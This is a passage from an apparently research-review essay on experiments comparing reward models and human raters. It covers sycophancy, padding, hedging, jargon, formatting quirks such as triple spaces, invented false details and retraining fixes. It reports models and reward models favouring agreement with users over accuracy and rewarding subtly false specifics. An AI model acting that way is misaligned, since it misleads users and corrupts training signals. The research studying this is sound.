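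Sun and Wang's result needs replication. The interaction between tone and agreement was only moderately significant (p = 0.033), and participants saw little difference between the tones, rating the complimentary AI 4.97 and the neutral AI 4.81 for how complimentary and warm they seemed. The experiment mainly measured authenticity and trust, so it doesn't show which reply a rater would have chosen.

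### How much agreement do people want?

The amount of agreement may matter too. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 Americans to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. One had no special instructions. Another, which the researchers call objective, had instructions to judge claims on their merits and push back on mistakes. The other two had instructions to be mildly or extremely agreeable.

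On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the default, which was already agreeable. On three sets of test questions in which the user states an opinion, the default sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

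Approval may therefore rise with agreement up to a point and then level off. If a reward model's scores kept rising with stronger agreement, the effect gap would be small for modest agreement and large for extreme agreement, so an experimenter should test both. However, the default's average satisfaction score was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a higher rating. Asking raters to choose between two replies might have revealed a preference that the scale could not.

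The extra agreement reduced accuracy in a separate test. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the correct answer 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the extremely agreeable version 9%. The human participants discussed opinions rather than these questions, so they weren't knowingly choosing the less accurate AI.

People may have rated the objective version lower because of its cold tone rather than its disagreement. Its instructions also told it to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, which would make it seem colder even when it agreed. Naveed and Fain point out that their experiment can't separate these explanations. If the tone was the problem, a developer could change the wording and keep the corrections, but if people disliked being corrected, raising their approval would mean giving up some accuracy.

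### Task, culture and rater

In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, the preference for agreement did not differ significantly between conversation topics. But all the topics concerned personal advice, where feeling understood may be part of what people want. Someone asking for a medication dose or a bug fix may care much less about feeling understood. A reward model trained mostly on personal conversations could therefore learn a preference for agreement that suits those users and then apply it to factual questions.

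Almost all this evidence comes from American or English-speaking raters. Kaptelinin and colleagues found no significant differences between students from Europe, Asia and Latin America, but only seven of their 24 participants came from outside Europe, so the study could have missed large cultural differences. Politeness also depends on the language, much as the effect of a hedge did for Rathi and colleagues' bilingual participants. A compliment that sounds normal in one language may sound insincere in another.

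Individual traits seem to matter less, at least for agreement. Cheng and colleagues measured traits including age, personality and attitudes to AI, and found none that significantly changed how agreement affected ratings of the AI. The journal version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment in which 801 people read the same replies but believed that either an AI or another person had written them. The stated source did not significantly change how strongly agreement convinced participants that they were in the right. Agreement convinced them more if they saw the adviser as objective, though the researchers measured this perception rather than assigning it.

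Whether raters wrote the prompt themselves may matter more than their personality. In all the experiments on agreement, participants were the user or imagined being the user. Crowdworkers who label training data often judge replies to a stranger's message, and a reply that flatters the stranger doesn't raise the rater's own self-esteem. If they disagree with the stranger, they may even prefer a reply that does too. Users rating their own conversations could therefore favor agreement more than crowdworkers rating the same texts. An experimenter can test this by first recording each rater's opinion, then randomly assigning raters to judge replies to either their own prompt or someone else's.

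## Experiments on reward models alone

Reward models are much easier to experiment on than people. An experimenter can cheaply score thousands of edited responses, repeat the experiment with edits from another rewriter, and test attributes that nobody would pay raters to judge. Such experiments have measured how reward models react to length, formatting, hedging and agreement with the user. The results depend heavily on how the researchers built the comparison.

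### Length matters less than it seems

Reber and colleagues tested leading open reward models of the time with double rewriting, which compares two rewrites so that their side effects tend to cancel. Naive estimates, which compare existing responses with and without an attribute, were much larger than the double-rewriting estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

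In one of their examples, an answer about the history of shooter games, written without capital letters, scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened that version, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain probably came from tidier writing. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly sampled answers of this kind. On average, extra length appears to add 0.019 to the score when we compare originals with rewrites, but only 0.002 when we compare rewrites with each other. Eight texts are too few to estimate an effect, and the difference between rewrites would also shrink if the second rewrite only partly restored the original length.

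The choice of estimate also affects how successful a correction appears. The company NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several suspected biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a bias towards length. Double rewriting suggests that the new model reduced the length bias less than the naive estimates imply, and that it may have started to penalise complexity. A developer who overestimates a bias and trains against it can overcorrect.

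### Searching for biases that nobody listed

Reber and colleagues chose their attributes in advance, so they could only find effects they had thought to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to propose the attributes as well. They count an attribute as a bias if it meets two conditions:

- Adding it raises the reward model's score on average.
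- An LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute in fewer than half the pairs, counting a tie as half a win.

The judge stands in for people here. The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for opinions on politicians:

1. Collect responses to prompts on the topic from six language models, and score them with the reward model.
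2. Show a language model several responses to the same prompt with their scores, and ask it which features go with the scores. The researchers reversed the scores, so that the model would look for flaws in the responses that the reward model liked best.
3. Merge similar suggestions into a starting set of 64 attributes.
4. Rewrite responses to add each attribute, then measure the change in reward and how often the judge prefers the result.
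5. Keep the attributes that best combine a high reward effect with a low judge win rate. Ask a language model for four variations of each, and test those too.
6. After five rounds of testing, check the survivors on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies. Discard any that fail, and any that the researchers don't consider undesirable.

A search that tries 320 attributes per topic will find some that look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a final test on prompts the search had not used and corrected for the number of candidates. An effect also had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward model benchmark at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics, and 10 passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge.

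The most surprising discovery was a preference for three spaces between words. It began with a single typo in one of the sampled responses, which led the search to try related attributes:

| Attribute | Change in reward | Judge preferred it in |
|---|---|---|
| Minor typos | −0.40 | 6% of pairs |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

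These figures are rough because they come from the small batches that guided the search. None of the sampled responses contained triple spaces, so nobody could have found this effect by comparing existing high-scoring and low-scoring responses. The preference appeared for most, but not all, conversational topics that call for plain text.

Another candidate attribute was a made-up quotation from an official, added to answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader pattern, so they wrote their own attribute, the inclusion of specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the edited answer in only 15.6% of pairs. The edit makes an answer more specific as well as less truthful, so the reward model may be responding to the specificity, which people also value when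 the details are true.

Formatting effects depended on the prompt. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that the reward model favoured. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. This preference may be appropriate for instructions, but a test on the broad mixture alone would have missed it.

For most attributes, Wang and colleagues compared a rewrite with the original response instead of rewriting twice, so any tidying by the rewriter could have inflated the effect on reward. They told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, and a language model that checked the pairs gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended attribute. Tidying is also unlikely to explain the effect of triple spaces.

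The search can miss biases too. Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model to see whether a language model would propose the right attribute from the sampled responses. It did so most often when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it. Later rounds can find rarer attributes, as they did with triple spaces. With the same total number of candidates, five rounds found more biases than one large round, although the researchers ran each version only once.

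### Hedging, padding and suggestions from the user

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers, so they did not need a judge. They tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. To test hedging, they wrote each answer once after "The answer is" and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Because nobody had to rewrite anything, the two versions could not differ in unintended ways.

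The table shows their results for hedging and two other tests. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Gives way to user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
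| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. When a hedged version and a plain version gave the same wrong answer, all five models preferred the plain one overall. Skywork-Llama-8B, which Wang and colleagues call Skywork-V2-8B, preferred the hedged wrong answer on only 0.7% of school maths questions. There were exceptions on some question sets, such as a general-knowledge set on which AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

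The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On a large set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could pick out that answer unaided, and 98.6% of the time when it could not. It penalised the hedge even on questions where some doubt was reasonable. However, the hedge made up most of a one-sentence response, and the same words might matter less in a long answer.

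For the padding test, a language model lengthened correct solutions to maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but it picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was much longer. It behaved like the length judge in the first section. All four recent models did worse when the correct solution was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training on data that developers had selected to remove a preference for long responses.

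The recent models' scores still rise with length on ordinary benchmark responses. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between reward and length there was 0.37, yet padding correct maths solutions lowered its accuracy by 25 points. These results come from different kinds of text and are compatible. Longer responses may tend to contain more useful content, which padding doesn't add. The padding could also have introduced mistakes or made the solutions harder to follow, so some of the penalty may be justified.

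For the last column of the table, Fein and colleagues took only the questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a line to the prompt in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The models then scored the user's answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate also varied by subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 51% on school maths questions but only 12% on general-knowledge ones.

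The order of the answer options in the prompt also mattered. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last.

### Removing a bias from inside the model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without retraining. The internal state that a reward model's final layer converts into a score is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these states for hedged answers, did the same for plain answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that separates hedged from plain text. They then removed the part of each internal state h that lies along this direction:

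h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

Here p · h measures how far the state extends along p, and α sets how much of that component is removed. At α = 1, all of it is removed.

Suppose the internal state has only two numbers, which the final layer adds together. A plain answer has the state (3, 4) and scores 7, while the hedged version has (1, 4) and scores 5. The direction between them is (1, 0). Removing it turns both states into (0, 4), so both versions score 4 and the penalty for hedging disappears. But if the first number also helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, that information disappears as well.

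The method worked well for hedging. With it, hedging a correct answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. For padding, the method raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% but lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, because DeBERTa could barely recognise correct solutions without using length.

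It failed for agreement with the user. The table shows two of the tests. "Gives way" means the model could answer correctly unaided but switched to the user's wrong answer. "Accepts help" means the model was wrong unaided but switched to the user's correct answer.

| Model and questions | Gives way, before → after | Accepts help, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, mixed reasoning tasks | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
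| AllenAI-Llama-8B, school maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

Skywork-Qwen-8B followed incorrect suggestions less often, but it also stopped using most of the correct ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, and the models' internal states don't seem to separate justified from unjustified agreement along a single direction.

Removing too much of a direction can also destroy useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues labelled correct and incorrect answers with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the models preferred high confidence when they had the right answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half of each direction left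 the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged. A developer would therefore have to tune how much to remove for each model.

### Explaining a single choice

The experiments described so far estimate average effects, but a developer may also want to know why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) studies this by editing the two responses along 15 preset attributes, such as clarity, correctness and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o makes the chosen response worse or the rejected response better. The attribute probably mattered to the reward model's choice if the edit reverses that choice, and probably mattered less if the choice stays the same.

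Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare two small reward models with the same architecture but different training data. In one example, both models preferred a response that declined to reveal whose phone number a user had found, so a standard accuracy test would score both as correct. The first model reversed its choice when GPT-4o made this response less appropriate, sensitive, relevant, assertive or informative. The second reversed its choice only when the response was made less sensitive or informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had detected the privacy risk, while the first was responding mainly to manner and helpfulness.

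When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the second model also, strangely, gave a refusal a higher score after GPT-4o added disrespectful language. Two larger models gave similar results. These are selected examples, and GPT-4o may have changed other things in the same edit.

The share of choices that an edit reverses is a poor measure of how much it changes the score. An edit that lowers a response's score by 1 point will reverse a choice if the response led by 0.5, but not if it led by 3. An attribute can therefore seem more important in one dataset than in another just because the original scores were closer together.

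*RewardExplainer* uses a language model, rather than a fixed list, to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response above another. It tests each reason by adding the proposed feature to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored response, which should lower its score. A reason passes only if both scores move as predicted. The researchers trained the explainer on reasons that had passed or failed this test, then evaluated it on 300 new response pairs for each of three reward models, with three reasons per pair.

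| Source of the proposed reasons | Both edits succeeded |
|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' preset attributes, with GPT-4o choosing three per pair | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o without a preset list | 35–38% |
| Trained explainer | 38–48% |

More than half of the trained explainer's reasons still failed, even though any change in the right direction counted as a success. In one successful example, removing an invitation to clarify the question lowered the score only from 4.63 to 4.31. The researchers don't report how often an irrelevant edit would pass. If irrelevant edits moved each score up or down at random, a quarter would pass both tests.

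A proposed reason can also pass a test because the edit changed something else. One response to a question about why cattle can fly was muddled and seemed to say that they have wings. The proposed reason was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that start with a direct answer. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the beginning raised the score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also added a clear and correct statement that the response had lacked. The removal test is more convincing here because the edited version still said that cattle cannot fly, but later in the text. That edit lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75.

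The researchers used some of the discovered reasons to retrain the reward models. They added features such as padding or polished wording to rejected responses, so that a model would learn not to reward them. On a test of such features, one model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training instead on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from additional training.

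### An effect on the model is not yet a mismatch

None of these experiments measured how people react to the same edits, so a reward model that penalises hedges may be copying its raters accurately. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also gave their lowest quality scores to responses written under a cautious instruction, although that instruction changed more than the tone. Fein and colleagues compared the models with a ranking they considered correct, which puts a hedged correct answer above any wrong answer. If raters break that rule as often as the model does, the effect gap is zero and the problem is in the preferences the model learned.

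The result for invented details has the same limit. The LLM judge preferred the invented version in 15.6% of pairs, but crowdworkers might be much less strict, since those in Wu and Aji's experiment reacted only weakly to major factual errors. If crowdworkers chose the invented version 45% of the time, and the reward model's scores were already in log-odds, the gap between the model and the crowdworkers would be 2.52 + 0.20 = 2.7, compared with 2.52 + 1.69 = 4.2 for the judge.

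Reward models also use very different scales. On one benchmark, Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between chosen and rejected responses ranged from 2.8 to 20.2 points across the four recent models. An effect of 2.52 points would be nearly as large as the smallest of these average gaps, but only about an eighth of the largest. Without human choices to calibrate the scores, we can't say how strong a preference those points represent.

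Even triple spaces need to be tested on human raters. Most people would probably find them irritating in plain text, but web pages normally display several spaces as one, so raters reading on a web page would see two identical responses. The entire effect of the spaces on the model's score would then be a mismatch with the raters' judgments.

*RewardExplainer* uses some human evidence when it looks for biases. A reason counts as a possible bias only if it passes both edit tests and the reward model gave a higher score to the response that the human rejected. However, a person may have rejected a response because of an error and still have liked its polished wording. A mismatch over the whole response therefore doesn't show that the attribute affects human judgments and model scores differently.

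Searching only for attributes that raise the model's score and that a judge dislikes also leaves out other kinds of mismatch. People may care about something that doesn't affect the score, such as a missing safety warning. Or lists may improve both human judgments and model scores, but have a far larger effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues' definition would exclude both cases, however large the difference in effect.

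## Experiments that give people and models the same edited texts

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human choices and model scores for the same edited responses, covering five attributes. Their study comes closest to the full test. Several other studies also compare people with models, but they test the two on different texts or measure different things in each.

### Five edits

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure and jargon using 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI models. To study sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" To study vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language-processing research and generated 22 similar ones.

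GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the attribute, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Raters and models compared the two rewrites. This is only half of the RATE procedure, because every original answer counts as lacking the attribute. The version without the attribute is therefore always the second rewrite, so any polish that builds up with rewriting slightly favours it.

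Some of the edits changed more than one thing. The vagueness instructions called for one version that touches briefly on many topics and another that goes deeper into a single topic. The printed example of a vague answer has eight labelled headings, while the precise answer is ordinary prose. A reward model that gives higher scores to text with headings could therefore appear to reward vagueness. The jargon edit has a similar problem. The plain version had to be easy for a non-expert to understand, so it may also explain things better.

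For structure, the paper's appendix gives the wrong instruction for the second rewrite, repeating the one that removes flattery. This is probably a copying error, since people strongly preferred the structured versions and would have had little reason to if both versions had kept their structure.

For every attribute except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain. Three of them judged each pair, choosing one version or declaring a tie, and had to explain their choice in writing. Having to explain their choices may have made them read more critically than the people who label training data. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs instead. They knew what the experiment was about and had already taken a position, since the paper describes a preference for vague answers to scientific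 questions as a clear flaw.

The four reward models ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained all of them on Skywork, a collection of preference data. The three LLM judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How people and models chose

The table gives the average results for the four reward models. The last column shows how often two raters, picked at random from the three who judged a pair, gave different answers. I calculated it from the paper's agreement rates, which count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. If the average agreement rate is a, two raters differ in a fraction 2(1 − a) of cases.

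| Attribute | Majority of raters chose the edited version | Reward models chose it | Reward models differed from the majority | Two raters differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about as often as the models | 89.5% | 12.6% | 39% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% | 56% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% | 45% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often | 40.6% | 52% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% | over 50% | 29% |

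The paper's text does not give the miscalibration rate for length, but the average over all five attributes is 39.4%, which leaves at most 44% for length. The human shares for length and jargon equal 30 of 89 pairs and 19 of 91, so they seem to exclude pairs where the raters tied or split three ways.

People and reward models agreed most closely on structure. Both chose the structured version about nine times in ten, mostly on the same pairs. They also agreed on average about sycophancy, with neither group leaning strongly either way. The sycophancy edit was mild because GPT-4o had instructions not to be over the top, and the raters were judging replies to somebody else's opinion. Users might have liked the same replies more if the opinion had been their own.

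People disliked padding, but the reward models preferred it. Most raters chose the longer version in only a third of the pairs. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers had preferred longer answers, but those answers could contain more advice. Here, the rewriter was told to add length and change nothing else. With 89 pairs, the human share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 26 points is very unlikely to be chance.

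The 47.5% share for jargon means that the reward models had almost no preference for or against it. The gap exists because people rejected jargon in four pairs out of five and the models did not penalise it. Correcting the models would therefore mean adding a penalty for jargon rather than removing a preference for it.

The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, but they also chose the sycophantic version far more often, in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for the human raters. Replacing the raters with these judges would therefore have introduced a preference for sycophancy that neither the raters nor the reward models showed. An LLM judge is also a poor substitute for people in a search for sycophancy, because it may favor the attribute that the search is meant to find.

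### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some of the miscalibration in the table could be noise. Two judges who each choose the edited version half the time, independently and at random, disagree on 50% of pairs even though on average they choose it equally often.

Sycophancy comes close to this case. If three raters flipped coins, they would be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the paper's agreement rate would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%. The actual rates were 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, so the raters agreed no more than they would have by chance, although samples of 85 and 89 pairs are too small to rule out slight real agreement. Since no model can predict a largely accidental majority, the reward models' 40.6% miscalibration on sycophancy is poor evidence that they misjudged what people prefer. The models differed from the majority less often than two raters differed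 from each other.

That comparison slightly favors the models, because a majority of three is less noisy than a single rater. On structure, length and sycophancy, the models matched the majority better than raters matched one another. They did slightly worse than that on jargon and much worse on vagueness, where they differed from the majority on more than half the pairs, while two raters differed on only 29%.

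Raters often disagreed about individual pairs, but that doesn't explain the average gap between raters and models on length. Random choices would pull the raters' preference for padded texts towards 50%, and they chose those texts well under half the time. The models tended to score the padded texts higher.

If the reward models had favoured jargon in a random 47.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed with the human majority in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 48.5% of pairs. They actually disagreed in more than 50%, so they were no better than random at distinguishing the few pairs in which most people preferred jargon from the many in which they didn't.

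Majority voting creates another distortion. Suppose that on every pair, 60% of individual raters would choose the edited version. A majority of three raters would choose it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. A reward model that had learned this preference perfectly would score the edited version 0.41 higher on every pair, so its skew rate would be 100%. Comparing the majority votes with the model would then show a gap of 35 points, even though the raters and the model have the same preference.

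If every pair were alike, a majority share of 33.7% for length would mean that individual raters chose the longer version about 39% of the time. The raters' dislike of padding was therefore probably weaker than the table suggests. The models' average skew rates can't be converted this way because they record only which version scored higher.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

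The training labels slightly favoured jargon, but the crowdworkers rejected it in 79% of edited pairs. Confounding could explain the reversal, since technical words tend to appear in answers by writers who know the subject, and people may choose those answers for their substance. If so, the training labels would give a reward model no evidence that people dislike the words themselves. The reversal could also reflect a difference in taste, because the crowdworkers and the people who produced the training labels were different groups and judged answers to different questions.

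This difference between the two groups affects the whole study, because a reward model is supposed to represent the preferences of the raters whose choices it learned from, and those raters never saw the edited pairs. If they liked padding more than the crowdworkers did, the models may reflect their preferences accurately. To test this, an experimenter could recruit raters, have them label ordinary pairs for training, and then show the same people the edited pairs.

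On the edited pairs, the correlation between having more of an attribute and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. The paper describes the attributes as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but that comparison divides 0.36 by 0.12 and drops the minus sign. This understates the mismatch, because on average more of the attribute made people slightly less likely to choose a response and made the models more likely to choose it.

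The average of −0.12 also combines attributes that people liked with ones they disliked. They usually chose structured answers and usually rejected jargon, so the human correlation looks weak partly because these opposite preferences cancel out. The results for each attribute are a better guide to whether people care about it.

The correlation between human preference and structure was much higher on the edited pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating the attribute made it more noticeable to raters. This effect is the main weakness of the side-by-side design, and it may have hidden a mismatch between people and the reward model. If people care less about lists when responses also differ in other ways, a reward model that scores the structured version higher nine times in ten could still be overvaluing structure in ordinary use.

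### Retraining on edited answers

To correct the reward models, the researchers trained them on new examples. They took existing pairs in which neither response had a given attribute, such as jargon, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They made between 500 and 1,000 pairs for each attribute and sometimes added ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

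The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between human and model skew rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The changes varied widely between attributes. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Attribute | Change in how often models chose the edited version | Change in miscalibration |
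|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, though both increases could be due to chance. The intervals treat the scores before and after retraining as separate samples. Since the models scored the same pairs both times, analyzing the change in each pair would probably give narrower intervals.

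Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the models favored structure as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so on average there was nothing to correct. But every new training pair labels the version with the attribute as the worse one, whatever people think of it, and nothing in the data indicates when the model has reached the human level. Retraining therefore moved the models away from human preferences on attributes that people like or don't mind.

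A developer could avoid this by first measuring the gap and retraining only where there is one. Human raters could also label the edited pairs. If 40% of raters prefer the padded version of an answer, the training set could mark the padded version as the winner in 40% of such pairs, which would teach the model to score padding slightly lower, by roughly the right amount.

Another experiment pooled the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the three attributes with a clear gap between models and people. The retrained models chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% but still above the human rate of 33.7%. The rate at which they chose the version with more jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. For the vaguer version, the rate fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Average performance on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9%.

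Some of this improvement may be specific to GPT-4o, which wrote the edits for both training and testing, largely from the same instructions. The models could therefore have learned to recognise its way of adding jargon. They could also have learned to give rewritten text lower scores in general, because only the losing response in each new training pair had been rewritten. The test pairs guard against this second problem because both versions are rewrites. Testing on edits by people or another model would show how far the correction generalises.

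### Certainty in short replies

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared reward scores with human data on expressions of certainty. The study used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions about the capitals of various countries. It varied how the replies opened, using 30 phrases that language models often produce. Some replies were plain statements, some contained a strengthener such as "I'm certain it's", and others a weakener such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

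In a separate experiment, 25 Americans saw similar questions and only the opening words of the AI's reply. They said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

| Wording | Mean reward | Share of times people relied on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthened | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakened | −1.86 | 10% |

People relied on weakened replies least, and the reward model also scored them lowest. People relied on plain and strengthened replies about equally, but the reward model scored strengthened replies 3.2 points lower than plain ones. If its scores were in log-odds, we would expect 96% of raters to choose the plain reply over the strengthened one.

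Relying on an AI's answer is different from preferring it, since someone may be glad that the AI admitted its doubts and look up the answer for that reason. To study preference, Zhou and colleagues examined four existing datasets on which the reward model had trained, one of them synthetic. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts about 9% more often than either strengthened or weakened ones.

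The human preference for plain text in these data is much smaller than the reward model's differences in score. It is tempting to conclude that the model exaggerated a slight human taste, but the two sides of the comparison don't match:

- The reward model judged very short replies that differed only in their opening phrase. The people who produced the datasets judged whole answers and summaries, in which one hedge may have had little influence.
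- The researchers chose the wording of the short replies. In the datasets, hedges occurred wherever the writer put them, perhaps more often in weak answers.
- All the short replies answered questions about capital cities, where doubt has little use except to warn of a possible mistake. The datasets covered many tasks.

The exaggeration may be real, and Fein and colleagues' more recent reward models also penalised hedges heavily. To measure it, an experimenter could show raters complete replies in all three wordings, with both correct and incorrect capitals, and score the same replies with the model. This would take little work, since nobody would have to rewrite anything.

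### When readers see only one version

Another study that comes close to this design examines the phrase "rather than", which many readers now associate with AI writing. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase's rate in papers on language processing was about seven times as high in 2026 as in 2019. To test whether reward models favour the phrase, they scored sentences from these papers with and without the "rather than" clause, using four reward models from the Skywork series.

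Deleting a clause also shortens the sentence and removes information, so the researchers made a third version that replaced the clause with one of the same length but no contrast. They also rated how positive each version sounded, to check whether sentiment explained the difference. They conclude that reward models give higher scores to the construction with the contrast. Any experiment that deletes part of a response could use the same two controls.

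Two authors read 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from, and marked those that annoyed them. One was annoyed by 11.5% of a random sample from 2026 and the other by 8.3%. In the full set, 91 uses annoyed the first reader and 66 annoyed the second, but only 19 annoyed both.

These two readers saw each sentence only in its original form, so the study can't show how much they would have liked it without the clause. They may have found a sentence annoying for another reason. Most uses of the clause annoyed neither reader, so they might well have agreed with the reward models about a typical sentence.

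The phrase annoys readers through repetition. Papers from 2026 use it eight times on average. From the rates above, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of papers contain at least one use that would annoy the first reader and 42% at least one that would annoy the second. A test on single sentences would miss this effect, even if it gave people and models the same pairs. Raters may likewise enjoy a compliment, list or hedge once but tire of them over a long conversation. Experimenters could test for this by varying how many times the attribute appears in a text and by having raters read several responses in a row.

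### When the edited answer is also false

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compared people's preferences with those of the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Both were given the same kind of choice, between a response that confirmed a user's mistaken belief in convincing prose and one that corrected it. Both tended to prefer the truthful response but sometimes chose the false one.

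This is evidence of a shared weakness, but it doesn't show that people and reward models have the same causal reasons, because the responses differed in several ways at once. A person may choose the false answer because it is persuasive and they don't know the facts, while a reward model may score it higher because it agrees with the user. Edited versions could distinguish these explanations. If making the false answer less persuasive stopped people from choosing it but the model still scored it higher, people and the model would have made the same mistake for different reasons.

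Bharadwaj and colleagues tested sycophancy mainly on matters of opinion, where an answer can agree with the user without being false. They found similar skew rates in people and reward models, but this similarity may not hold when flattery and accuracy conflict.

### Simulated respondents and trade-offs

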